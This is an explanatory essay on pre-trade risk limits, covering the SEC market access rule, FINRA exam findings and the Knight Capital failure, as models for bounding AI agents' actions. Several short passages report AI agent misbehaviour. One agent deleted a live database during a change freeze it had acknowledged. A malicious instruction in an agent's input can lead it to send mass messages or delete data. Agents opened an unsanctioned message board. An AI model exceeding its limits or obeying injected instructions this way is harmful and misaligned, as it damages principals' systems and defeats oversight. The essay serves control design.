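# Pre-trade risk controls and exposure limits as models for bounding AI agents' actions

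## How a pre-set limit bounds damage without predicting behaviour

A pre-trade risk control automatically checks each order to buy or sell a security, such as a share, before it reaches the market, and refuses any order that would break a limit fixed in advance. These checks spread as trading moved from people to programs, and in 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required them for brokers with direct access to a market.

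The same idea now appears in the design of AI systems. Some AI agents can buy goods, send messages and delete files without anyone watching each step, and nobody can list in advance everything they might do. A limit works without such a list. If the payment system releases no more than $100 to an agent, the agent cannot spend more than that, whatever it tries to buy.

### Orders, agents and gates

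An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something, often at a stated price. Its notional value is the quantity times the price, so an order for 300 shares at $20 has a notional value of $6,000. An exchange is a marketplace that matches buy orders with sell orders. Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange, so ordinary investors send their orders through a broker, a firm that trades on its customers' behalf. An order becomes a trade only when the exchange finds a match, and many orders are never matched.

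An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) covers agents that operate a web browser, write code in a company's repository, answer customers, or act through email and calendars. A single malicious instruction in something such an agent reads can cause it to send mass messages, delete data or misuse passwords. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent or trader acts, and who bears the loss.

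Exposure is the value that could be lost from actions already taken or committed to. An unmatched order counts towards it because the principal has committed to the trade. A gate is the point that every action must pass through, where a check can refuse it before it takes effect. The gate for a share order is usually the broker's software, and for an AI agent it might be a payment service or the program that relays the agent's commands to other systems.

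A gate can apply several kinds of limit:

- A size cap sets a maximum for a single order or action.
- A rate limit sets a maximum number of actions in a given time. Traders call it a throttle.
- An aggregate limit puts one ceiling on the sum of exposure, across all of a customer's orders and, where there are several, across accounts, exchanges or agents.
- A permission scope lists the actions and resources that a credential, such as a password or access key, allows its holder to use.

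Limits can also be hard blocks, which refuse the action, or soft blocks, which warn the user and let them continue. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade body, uses both for the maximum position a trader may build up in a day. The system warns the trader as they get close to the limit, then rejects orders that would exceed it. The guide also recommends that the system refuse every order in an instrument that has no maximum order size set.

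### The SEC's example, one limit at a time

In the release accompanying its 2010 rule, the SEC observed that high-speed algorithms could place more than 1,000 orders a second. It calculated that if a faulty algorithm kept repeating an order for 300 shares at $20, and nobody detected the problem for two minutes, it would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The total notional value of the orders a program sends is the product of its orders per second, the seconds until someone stops it, and the notional value per order. Each kind of limit acts on a different one of these factors.

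A size cap of $10,000 would stop none of these orders, because each is worth $6,000. A cap of $5,000 would stop them, but it would also block legitimate orders of the same size, and a fault that produced orders for 200 shares would stay below it. Size caps are better suited to catching a single order entered with too many zeros, which is why traders call them "fat-finger" limits.

A rate limit of 10 orders a second cuts the two-minute total to 1,200 orders, or $7.2 million. That is a hundredth of the original figure, but the total keeps growing until someone notices the problem, and after an hour it reaches $216 million. A rate limit also does not restrict the size of each order. Adding a $10,000 cap on order size means exposure cannot grow faster than $100,000 a second.

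Now suppose the gate has an aggregate limit of $5 million. It keeps a running total and refuses any order that would take the total over the limit. The first 833 orders come to $4,998,000, and the gate refuses the next because it would bring the total to $5,004,000. At 1,000 orders a second, this takes 0.83 seconds. The total stays below $5 million whether the owners notice in two minutes or two days, as long as nobody resets it.

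A warning would have done little here. If a soft block alerts the broker when the total passes $4 million, the alert goes out at the 667th order, and the algorithm reaches the hard limit a sixth of a second later. The SEC suggested "early warning" alerts to brokers, and these make sense for a customer who approaches a limit over an afternoon, but only refusing further orders limits the damage from a runaway program.

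When the gate refuses orders, it also stops the customer's genuine trading, because it cannot distinguish genuine orders from faulty ones. The blocked orders may include sales that would undo the damage. FIA's guide addresses a similar problem with kill switches, which disable a participant's trading altogether. It advises that a switch may let through orders that reduce risk while blocking those that add to it.

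### When the bound holds

The $5 million ceiling holds if every action passes the gate, the gate measures the right quantity, and the limited party cannot change the limit. These conditions resemble the general reference monitor concept in computer security, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as the necessary and sufficient properties of any mechanism that enforces a constraint. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) lists these properties: the system always invokes the mechanism, nobody can bypass it or tamper with it, and it is small and simple enough to analyse and test.

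It can be surprisingly hard to tell whether every action passes the gate. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending limits for AI agents, cites a case from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent had received and acknowledged the instruction, but "nothing in the execution path enforced the freeze". The paper reports the same kind of defect in its own software, which its authors found only after proving their results about the software's limits. Everything an operator could inspect was correct. The authors would have found the defect sooner if they had asked which test fails when someone deletes the enforcement.

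Limits checked separately can also allow too much exposure in total. A customer with a $5 million limit at each of five exchanges can run up $25 million if each exchange counts only its own orders. The SEC's answer was to split the total limit. A broker that allows a customer $1 million across five exchanges may set $200,000 at each, but may not raise one exchange's limit because the customer has left another's unused. Likewise, when a company's many purchasing agents draw on one budget, their separate limits should add up to no more than that budget.

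What the gate measures matters as much as where it is placed. During the consultation on the rule, one commenter wanted brokers to count only executed orders. The SEC refused because exposure builds up so quickly that a broker would learn of a breach only after it had happened. It did let brokers discount waiting orders for strategies in which few orders execute, using a reasonable model of how many will. The limit then depends on a forecast. Suppose the model predicts that one order in ten will execute, so the gate counts each $6,000 order as $600. The $5 million limit now admits 8,333 orders with a face value of about $50 million, in a little over eight seconds. If the fault also makes every order execute, the true exposure is ten times the limit. The SEC therefore told brokers who use such models to keep checking their accuracy.

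A cap on notional value also misses some errors. One of the SEC's examples of a typing error is an order for 2,000 shares at $2 entered as 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so no cap on value can tell them apart, and catching the error requires checking the price against the market. With AI agents, the mismatch between what a limit measures and the damage an action can do may be worse. A rate limit counts a command that erases a whole disk as one action, the same as a command that reads one line of a file.

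The SEC required brokers to keep direct and exclusive control of the risk checks, reasoning that a customer who controlled them would be "policing itself". FIA's guide likewise recommends that staff independent of trading manage position limits wherever possible, and says that a trader should not be able to override a kill switch the broker has thrown. Storing an AI agent's budget in a file the agent can edit would be the equivalent mistake. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes writing a trading agent's limits as fixed axioms in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, so that the gateway rejects any oversized order because its proof fails. This puts the limit out of the model's reach, but someone still has to write the axioms correctly. Some prototypes use a language model for this, to turn a written policy into executable rules. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI agents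 in finance, warns that this step introduces randomness into a layer that is supposed to behave the same way every time.

### Exposure and loss

What the gate caps is exposure. The loss that follows depends on prices and on how much the principal can get back.

If all 833 orders execute, the customer owns 249,900 shares that cost $4,998,000. If the price stays near $20, the customer can sell them again and lose little beyond trading costs. But on 6 May 2010, US markets fell more than 5% within minutes before recovering. A 5% fall would take these shares to $19, and the customer would lose $249,900 by selling at that moment. Without the limit, the same fall on a $720 million position would cost $36 million. A buyer who pays in full can never lose more than the purchase price, so a cap on exposure also caps the loss on purchases, though usually very loosely. It does not cap the loss on short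 selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later, because the price can rise without limit in the meantime.

Some firms therefore try to limit loss directly. Value at risk is the common measure. *Agentic Trading* gives the example of a 99% one-day value at risk of $1 million, meaning the firm estimates that the portfolio will lose more than $1 million on only one day in a hundred. Conditional value at risk estimates the average loss on those bad days. Both measures are closer to what the principal cares about than notional value is. But unlike notional value, which is just quantity times price, they depend on a model of how prices move, so a limit built on them fails when the model is wrong.

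Recovery can shrink the loss further. Exchanges sometimes cancel trades that resulted from an obvious error, and the SEC hoped that better checks would lead to fewer of these "broken trades". The residual loss is what remains after refunds, reversals and other recovery. For AI agents, it varies greatly between actions that look alike when they are checked. A shop may refund a mistaken purchase, and a company with a good backup can restore a deleted file, but nobody can recall ten thousand emails once customers have read them.

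### Why no forecast is needed

The theory behind the gate comes from computer security. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has information only about the steps taken so far, not about future steps or what the program might have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen, where any violation occurs at a definite step. The $5 million limit is a rule of this type, because any breach would happen at a particular order, and the gate needs only the running total and the current order to detect it.

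A gate therefore cannot approve an order on the basis of what the algorithm is expected to do next. If an algorithm is programmed to buy $6 million of shares and sell them a second later, a gate with a $5 million limit must still refuse the purchase, because the program might halt before the sale. Schneider's analysis also shows that several such mechanisms in a row enforce all their rules at once, so a firm can add an aggregate limit behind a size cap without redesigning either.

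*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's account by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A pre-trade control can prevent an order but can only observe a fall in the share price, so its limit bounds exposure but not loss.

The alternative to a gate is to establish in advance that the program will behave acceptably, which looks very hard for AI agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines a "safety envelope" of states that an agent must never enter, but acknowledges that checking every plan an open-ended agent might produce may be intractable. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) goes further, arguing that proper safety mechanisms added after the fact are impossible for idealised agents. Interaction between agents makes their behaviour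 even harder to predict. The paper describes an incident in which one agent opened an unsanctioned message board, and the behaviour that followed seems to have spread from agent to agent through messages. Testing each agent on its own would probably have missed this. A limit on the agents' combined spending applies whether or not anyone predicts such behaviour, provided that the limit covers the whole group.

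This is why limits appeal to people who run agents, who can then allow them more freedom within those limits. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the coding agent Codex CLI can offer a "full-auto" mode because it works in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer that bounds the damage. The paper recommends nesting such limits, with the sandbox innermost, followed by network restrictions, rate limits and a budget cap, to contain actions that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. The paper acknowledges that every tighter limit also takes away something useful the agent could have done.

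Limits on money are easy to enforce because a gate can add up the amounts. *Pandora's Toolbox* points out that in practice nobody can write down "dangerous" as a formula, and a gate can refuse only what someone has specified. Schneider's example of a rule that no such mechanism can enforce exactly is a rule against leaking secrets. Whether a program has leaked a secret depends partly on what it would have done if the secret had been different, which the gate cannot observe. The gate can instead enforce a cruder rule, such as refusing every outgoing message once the program has read a file. That rule stops an AI agent from emailing the file to a stranger, but it also stops the agent from emailing its principal a summary.

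## The SEC Market Access Rule of 2010

Before the rule, a large share of US stock orders reached the exchanges without passing through any broker's risk checks. An exchange identifies each member by a code, called a market participant identifier, and holds the member responsible for every order that carries it. Some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders under the broker's code. With direct market access, those orders went through the broker's systems first, while with sponsored access they went straight to the exchange. "Naked" or unfiltered access was sponsored access with no checks before the orders reached the exchange.

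Sponsored access saved time, which mattered to trading firms whose systems responded in under a millisecond. It also helped customers keep their strategies confidential and could lower their fees, because exchanges gave volume discounts and a broker could pool many customers' trades under one code. The SEC cited estimates by the research firm Aite Group that sponsored access made up half of the daily trading volume in US shares, and naked access 38%. Lime Brokerage, which commented on the rule, put naked access at 10% to 38%, so the true share is uncertain.

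A broker that offered naked access took on the financial risk of trades it might not know about and could not stop. Some brokers relied only on their customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, compared this unfiltered access to giving your car keys to a friend who has no licence and letting him drive alone, in a remark quoted on the blog of the brokerage firm Themis Trading.

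On 30 September 2008, two years before the rule, erroneous orders from one market participant briefly pushed Google's shares down by as much as 93%. In 2009 the broker Southwest Securities reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after its controls failed to enforce the credit limits it had set for another broker that traded through it, and that broker went far over them.

### A proposal, a crash and a vote

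The SEC published its proposal on 26 January 2010, three weeks after erroneous trades drove shares of the technology company Rambus down about 35% in a day. The SEC received 47 comment letters, nearly all supporting the proposal's aim. The crash described earlier happened on 6 May. All five commissioners voted to adopt the rule on 3 November, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access* reported that day.

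The SEC proposed the rule more than three months before the crash and adopted it "substantially as proposed" six months after the crash, so the crash does not appear to have led to the rule. In the final release, the SEC cites the crash as an example of how quickly prices can move and warns that a computer fault or typing error could set off a similar shock.

The rule would not have covered the start of the crash, which was in stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows an index of share prices. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees those, while the SEC's rule covers only securities, such as shares, options and bonds. Once the fall spread to shares, brokers' checks might have refused some orders, such as those priced far from the market. However, they would have allowed orders from any customer that stayed within its credit limit and sold at the going price. These checks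 measure each customer's exposure separately, and prices can collapse while every customer is within its limit. To address that problem, the SEC worked with the exchanges on circuit breakers that pause trading in a single stock after a sharp price move.

### What the rule requires, paragraph by paragraph

Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with "market access", which paragraph (a) defines as access to trading in securities on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a venue that matches orders without being a registered exchange). The definition includes brokers that trade for themselves or for customers. It applies regardless of who or what decides to trade, so it also covers orders from an AI agent that trades through a broker. Some commenters wanted a narrower rule because they considered ordinary brokerage less risky than naked access. The SEC disagreed because a malfunction or typing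 mistake can happen under any arrangement.

Unlike exchanges, alternative trading systems may admit firms that are not brokers, and the proposed definition of market access would have left those firms' orders unchecked. None of the nine commenters who addressed this gap wanted to leave such orders outside the rule. The final version requires the broker that operates the system to check them.

Paragraph (b) sets out a broker's general duty to establish, document and maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. It makes an exception for brokers that exchanges use to forward orders to other exchanges with better prices. Those orders have already passed one broker's checks, and eight commenters worried about applying the rule to the forwarding brokers. The SEC excused these brokers from every requirement except the check for erroneous orders, which it kept because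 forwarding software can malfunction too.

Under the financial limits in paragraph (c)(1), the broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, both covering total exposure, and must reject any order that would exceed either. Where appropriate, it must also set narrower limits, for example by industry or individual security. The SEC expects the broker to look into each customer's business, finances and trading patterns before choosing that customer's threshold, and to keep a record of the decision.

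The same paragraph requires brokers to prevent erroneous orders by rejecting those that exceed suitable price or size limits, either one at a time or over a short period, and those that look like duplicates. Checking over a short period matters because a faulty algorithm can send thousands of orders that each look normal. To catch pricing mistakes, the SEC suggested rejecting orders that bear no reasonable relation to the quoted price. This check would stop the mistyped order from the last section, which a cap on value would let through.

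Paragraph (c)(2) covers legal requirements, and some of its controls work like permission scopes. They must stop a customer from trading securities it is not allowed to trade. If a broker is not qualified to trade options, its systems must automatically block every options order. Brokers must also restrict their trading systems to people and accounts they have approved in advance. The SEC expects brokers to vet users, keep the equipment physically secure and verify each user's identity.

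The broker's surveillance staff must also receive a report of each trade immediately after it happens. The broker can use these reports to see how much of the exposure it counted before the trade has become actual holdings, though they come too late to prevent the trade.

Paragraph (d) puts all of these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Paragraph (e) requires the broker to review their effectiveness regularly and to review its market-access business as a whole at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Commenters called the certificate burdensome, and some wanted a compliance officer or an outside firm to sign it instead. The SEC kept the requirement because it wanted the firm's most senior person to answer for the controls. It estimated that certification would take a chief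 executive five hours a year, at a cost of $20,275.

### Why the limits count orders before they execute

In a comment on the rule, Goldman Sachs asked the SEC to count only executed orders toward the limit. Under its proposal, a broker would block new orders and cancel waiting ones only after executed trades had exceeded the limit.

Suppose a customer with a $1 million limit places 500 orders to buy $10,000 of shares each, all slightly below the current price. If the price drops suddenly, all 500 may execute almost at once. A gate that counts executions takes no action until the customer has bought more than $1 million of shares. It then tries to cancel the remaining orders, but these may execute before the cancellations arrive, and the customer could end up with $5 million of shares. A gate that counts orders as they enter refuses every order after the 100th, so the customer can never buy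 more than $1 million.

Counting every order in full, though, requires limits far above what some trading firms expect to trade, because they constantly place and cancel orders at many prices and only a few of those orders execute. Suppose a firm usually has $50 million of orders waiting and expects 5% of them to execute. It would still need a $50 million limit to do its normal business. Commenters warned that counting orders in full would drive away trading, and they proposed algorithms that would estimate exposure from past rates of execution and cancellation.

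The SEC's compromise was the model-based discount for waiting orders described in the last section. The discount is least accurate during a steep fall in prices, when accuracy matters most, because such a fall tends to execute all of a firm's waiting buy orders together. The SEC's instruction to keep checking the model's accuracy helps with gradual changes in trading but is unlikely to help in a sudden crash, since the model's errors show up only after the orders have executed.

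### One million dollars across five venues

In a comment, the operator of BIDS Trading asked for flexibility to set a customer's credit limit market by market. The SEC answered with the example in the last section, in which the broker splits a $1,000,000 limit into $200,000 at each of five venues.

The gate at each venue must check orders as if the customer had already used all $800,000 available at the other four. Suppose the customer has bought $150,000 of shares at one venue and nothing elsewhere. If it then tries to buy another $100,000 at the same venue, the gate rejects the order, even though the customer's total would be only $250,000, a quarter of its credit.

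Letting the customer shift unused credit between venues would be more convenient, but the limits would no longer guarantee that total spending stays within $1,000,000. If the broker raises one venue's limit to $1,000,000 because the others are idle, the customer can spend $1,000,000 there and then $200,000 at each of the other four, or $1,800,000 in total. If all five gates raise their limits to $1,000,000 at once because each has no record of trades elsewhere, the customer can spend $5,000,000.

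Fixed limits prevent this even if the five gates never exchange information. But if the total is split evenly, a customer who trades at a single venue can use only a fifth of its credit. The broker can reduce this waste by splitting the total unevenly. For a customer who trades mainly at one venue, it might set $600,000 there and $100,000 at each of the others, which still adds up to $1,000,000. Without fixed limits, the broker needs a single running total, and every order must wait for a check against it.

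### Why the broker controls the limits

Many commenters thought that exchanges should run at least some of the checks. An exchange could apply the same checks to every order it received, whichever broker sent it, and some exchanges already offered such tools. The SEC still gave brokers the primary responsibility, because the broker bears the immediate financial risk of every order sent under its code. The five-venue example shows another reason to make brokers responsible, since an exchange that checks only its own orders cannot enforce a total across all five venues.

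Brokers may use software from an exchange or an outside vendor, but they must be able to monitor it in real time, and only they may control its settings. A vendor may change a setting only when the broker specifically tells it to, and standing instructions are not enough. The broker must also investigate whether the software works, because the SEC does not accept a vendor's assurances, even from an exchange.

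The rules are stricter for software from the customer. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, argued that customers' technology could be as effective as anyone else's. Another commenter wanted brokers to be able to buy a customer's risk system, remove the customer's control over it, and use it on that customer. The SEC rejected both ideas and required the technology to be independent of the customer and its affiliates. A customer may still add its own tighter limits, but the broker cannot rely on them.

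A small broker may know its clients well but reach the exchange through a larger firm that has never dealt with them. In that case, the SEC lets the larger firm sign over certain legal checks, such as watching for manipulation in clients' accounts, if the smaller firm is better placed to carry them out. The larger firm must keep reviewing how well the smaller firm does this, and it remains responsible if the checks fail. This exception covers only the legal checks in paragraph (c)(2), so the larger firm cannot hand over the credit threshold or the checks for erroneous orders.

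### Why the rule contains no numbers

Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker's controls to be "reasonably designed" to achieve the stated aims, but it does not specify a maximum order size, a credit limit or a permitted distance from the market price. Commenters generally supported this approach. The American Bar Association's securities committee wanted the SEC to state that the standard would not burden small brokers unreasonably, and the SEC agreed that one set of controls would not suit every firm.

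For example, a single limit on duplicate orders would be hard to choose. If a retail investor sends the same order five times in a second, it is probably a mistake, but a high-speed trading firm may do this on purpose. The SEC said that a reasonable check might well be more tolerant of the high-speed firm, and told brokers to consider each customer's trading patterns and order history.

The drawback is that brokers can't be certain in advance that they have complied. Deutsche Bank worried that the SEC could find a broker in violation for not setting narrow enough limits by industry or security. The SEC replied that brokers should decide what was appropriate based on their own business and customers. A broker could also satisfy the wording with a limit so high that no order would ever reach it, unless someone checked whether the limit was reasonable, which in practice is largely left to examiners.

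### What it cost, and what happened to trading

The SEC estimated that 1,375 brokers would have to comply, at a total cost of $114.4 million to set up the controls, or about $83,000 per broker, and $112.9 million a year to run them. Commenters put the cost much higher, some at $1 million or more per year for a single firm. The SEC replied that its figure was an average and that most brokers already had nearly everything they needed. To illustrate, it assumed that 95% would only upgrade existing systems and 5% would build new ones.

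The SEC also conceded that the checks would slow orders down and that the rule might end some small trading firms' strategies and reduce trading overall. On 30 November 2011, the day the credit and capital checks became compulsory, Flanagan (2011) reported in *Market Access Rule Debated* that Adam Afshar, the head of an automated trading firm, had warned of a "two-tier market" in which brokers traded fast and their customers slowly.

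*Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examined trading when the checks began and found that the delay had an unexpected benefit. When news changes a share's value, liquidity providers, who post standing offers to buy and sell, must update their offers before someone faster trades against the old ones. They recover their losses to these better-informed traders, known as adverse selection, by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which raises trading costs for everyone. The study found that the new checks slowed the fastest traders and forced some of their strategies out of the market. Liquidity providers then had more time to update their offers, and trading became cheaper.

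The *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"* gives detailed results for 120 US stocks, split equally between large, medium and small companies, over four months around 30 November 2011. Adverse selection is measured by how far the price moved against the liquidity provider in the seconds after each trade. Once the checks began, this movement was smaller by 0.005% of the share price five seconds after a trade, or about 30 cents on the SEC's example order of 300 shares at $20. After 15 seconds, the reduction was 0.002% for large companies and 0.010% for small ones.

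Two other results suggest that the delay was responsible. When a new best offer appeared, the share of trades that hit it in roughly 200 microseconds fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that took longer than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. For large stocks, the share of fast trades fell by only 0.7 points. Liquidity providers on Nasdaq also made a larger share of their changes to offers within a few milliseconds of a trade on another exchange.

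*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* concludes that competition passed the entire gain on to the people who traded against the standing offers. Liquidity providers' earnings per trade, after accounting for adverse price movements, did not change, while the amount that other traders paid them fell.

Prices and trading volumes can change at the end of a year for unrelated reasons, so the researchers repeated the test around 30 November 2012 and found no significant effect. They also compared the medium and small US stocks with similar Canadian stocks that traded only in Canada. Trading costs, trading and quoting all fell in the US relative to Canada. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main test, because the researchers had only daily data for those stocks and could not find good matches for the largest US companies. It is also hard to rule out some other change in US markets at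 about the same time.

This is good evidence that the worst predictions about liquidity were wrong, at least for this sample. It provides little evidence about whether the rule achieved its main purpose, because a study of ordinary trading costs cannot measure how many runaway algorithms brokers stopped. The improvement also came partly at the expense of traders who lost their speed advantage.

### What examiners keep finding

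The SEC's first case under the rule arose from Knight Capital's losses in August 2012, but most supervision is more routine. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, examines brokers and publishes the problems it finds.

FINRA's *Market Access Controls* (2017) shows how loose a "reasonable" limit could be. One firm had given individual traders at an affiliated broker buying power of hundreds of millions of dollars each, and several billion dollars combined, without data to justify those amounts. Another firm capped orders in each security at 500% of its average daily trading volume. For a stock that trades a million shares a day, that would allow an order for five million.

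Some firms also set higher limits than they realised. If a customer had several accounts, user names or trading platforms, each with its own threshold, the customer's real limit was the sum of those thresholds. The SEC's five-venue example avoids this by starting with a total limit and dividing it among the venues.

In bond trading, some firms used warnings where the rule requires a hard block, and one firm's system blocked customers only after they had entered an order that broke the limit. Such a system doesn't restrict the size of that order, so a customer who has used $999,000 of a $1,000,000 limit could enter an order for $10 million and be blocked only afterwards.

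FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports many of the same problems in its findings for 2026. Some firms set credit, capital and order-size limits at unreasonable levels for their business, or could not show why they had chosen them. Some had no adequate procedures for raising a limit during the day. A broker may have good reason to give a customer more credit for a busy afternoon, but the higher limit stays in place unless someone restores the old one. FINRA recommends that firms require approval for each increase, record the reason, and test any automatic process meant to reverse it.

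Firms also left some types of order out of their checks, such as limit-on-close orders, which execute at the day's closing price if it is acceptable to the customer, and orders whose price automatically follows the market. Price checks can be a nuisance for these orders because firms may deliberately price them aggressively, but a control that skips a type of order can't limit the errors in those orders. FINRA calls the exclusions impermissible and recommends that controls cover all orders in all trading sessions.

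A check applied to every order can still miss their combined effect. Brokers often split a large sale into many smaller "child" orders. Suppose the price starts at $20, each child order pushes it down by 1%, and the price check allows orders up to 3% below the current price. Every child order passes, because the check compares it with a price that earlier orders have already lowered. After ten orders, the price is about $18.09, almost 10% down. FINRA describes a better practice of using the price at the start of the sale as a benchmark. With a 3% limit measured from $20, the check blocks any child order below $19.40, which stops the sale after three orders.

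Reliance on vendors also remains a problem. In 2017 FINRA found firms that did not know their own thresholds because a trading venue had set them. In 2026 it again found firms that did not understand how their vendors' controls worked, and firms that let an exchange or alternative trading system set their financial limits without their involvement. The rule's requirement of direct and exclusive control was meant to end this practice. FINRA does not say how many firms had each problem, so its findings do not show whether compliance has improved, but these mistakes still occur more than a decade after brokers had to comply.

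The findings also include some firms that could not document what they had covered in their annual review and had no inventory of the systems, limits and functions involved. FINRA's recommendations include checking that hard blocks trigger when an order breaches a limit. A chief executive can sign a certificate on the strength of written procedures, but only a test of this kind will reveal that the blocks are letting orders through.

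## Knight Capital, August 2012: limits that were not connected to the orders

On 1 August 2012, eight months after US brokers had to start checking orders against credit and capital limits, Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the stock market. Knight, a New Jersey broker, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, for its customers and for itself. In about 45 minutes it built up positions worth $6.65 billion, and it lost more than $460 million getting out of them. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the agency's case against the firm, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

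### Old code on one of eight servers

Knight's router, SMARS, received customers' "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's system, split each into smaller "child" orders, and sent these to exchanges and other venues. In July 2012 Knight was preparing the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, which was due to open on 1 August. The new code would replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

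Power Peg also sent out child orders, and it originally used a count of the shares already traded to stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, for use in another application, and did not retest Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending child orders if anything switched it on again.

The programmers then reused an old flag to activate the new code. The flag was a yes-or-no setting on each order that had once activated Power Peg, so reusing it was safe only if the new code had replaced Power Peg on every server. Knight installed the new code in stages starting on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

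### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares, the router should have bought them, perhaps in five child orders of 100 shares each, and then stopped. Power Peg instead kept sending child orders, and Knight itself became the owner of the extra shares. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

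Power Peg processed 212 small parent orders from customers. They led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares, or almost 1.9 million shares per order. Knight ended up with a long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

The average trade was for about 99 shares, so a cap on order size would probably have let nearly all of these orders through. The pace of trading was much more unusual. Monitoring alarms at the market-data firm *Nanex* (2012) went off for hundreds of stocks from the opening bell, and trading in several stocks stayed above 100 trades a second.

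### Why the controls did not act

Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled some customers' orders inside the firm, all of which came before the router. The 212 orders passed these checks because they were correct. The error arose afterwards, when the router turned them into child orders, and Knight had no adequate check on what came out of the router. The SEC suggested a simple check that would compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. In the 500-share example, this check could have refused the sixth child order.

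One control carried over from parent orders to their child orders. When the router received a parent order, Knight capped its price at 9.5% above the best available selling price for a purchase, or 9.5% below the best available buying price for a sale. If a stock was on offer at $20, no child order could pay more than $21.90. But Knight did not apply the cap to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders. Even if applied, the cap would have been a weak defence because it limited the price of each share and not the number of shares, so Power Peg could have kept buying at any price up to $21.90.

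The limit that came closest to covering the problem was on Knight's 33 Account. Among other things, this account held trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer's order, including Power Peg's excess trades. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account's gross position, the total of what it owned and what it had sold short. But Knight had not linked the account to any automated control on the firm's overall exposure, so the router kept sending orders after the account passed its limit. If the whole unintended position landed there, the account finished at more than 3,000 times its limit.

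Some of Knight's trading groups also had position limits, but these did not count outstanding orders. The firm as a whole had no capital threshold that could block an order, although the market access rule required one.

Knight relied mainly on a program called PMON, which displayed positions after trades had happened. PMON did not send alerts or show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember each account's limit to notice a breach. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures that morning were inaccurate.

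The first warnings came before any damage, at about 8:01, when orders for pre-market trading reached the router and an internal system began e-mailing a group of staff. Before 9:30 it sent 97 e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

In one of Knight's trading groups, certain strategies shut down automatically when their profits and losses went outside set limits, but the $2 million limit had no such mechanism. It was a recorded limit, a number that a person could compare with the account's position, and it had no effect on an order unless that person stepped in. An enforced limit is a condition that the system tests before it releases each order. The two can look identical in a list of controls, so telling them apart requires checking what happens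 to the next order after the total exceeds the limit. Billing alerts that notify a user without stopping the spending are also recorded limits.

### Forty-five minutes

Senior staff at Knight saw positions accumulating in the 33 Account when the market opened. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the New York Stock Exchange contacted the firm "within minutes" of the opening bell.

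Staff took much longer to find the cause. The 33 Account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where a position had come from. Knight had no procedures for handling a serious incident, including when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and its technology team looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software* cites two people briefed on the matter, who said that staff went through eight sets of software before they found the fault.

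One attempted repair spread the fault from one server to all eight. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, since undoing the latest change is a reasonable first guess when a system fails on the day of a new release. This left those servers with Power Peg as well, and further customer orders activated it there.

The trading figures are consistent with a growing problem. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that total volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. The gap was widest at 9:58, when volume was six times greater than usual. The failed repair may have contributed to that peak, but the SEC's order does not give the time of the repair.

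Other traders could not understand why Knight had not switched the system off. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him. Part of the explanation may be that Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell throughout the day. According to Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012), market makers must stay open for business unless there is a major error, whereas other high-speed traders can stop at the first sign of trouble. This might explain some hesitation in the first minutes, but it hardly explains a 45-minute delay.

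Flanagan (2012) reported in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* that kill switches were a main topic at the SEC's meeting with industry representatives that October. An exchange that can cut off a broker doesn't have to wait for the broker to find its own fault. But a manual switch still depends on someone being willing to halt a large firm's business on incomplete information.

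### From a $6.65 billion position to a $460 million loss

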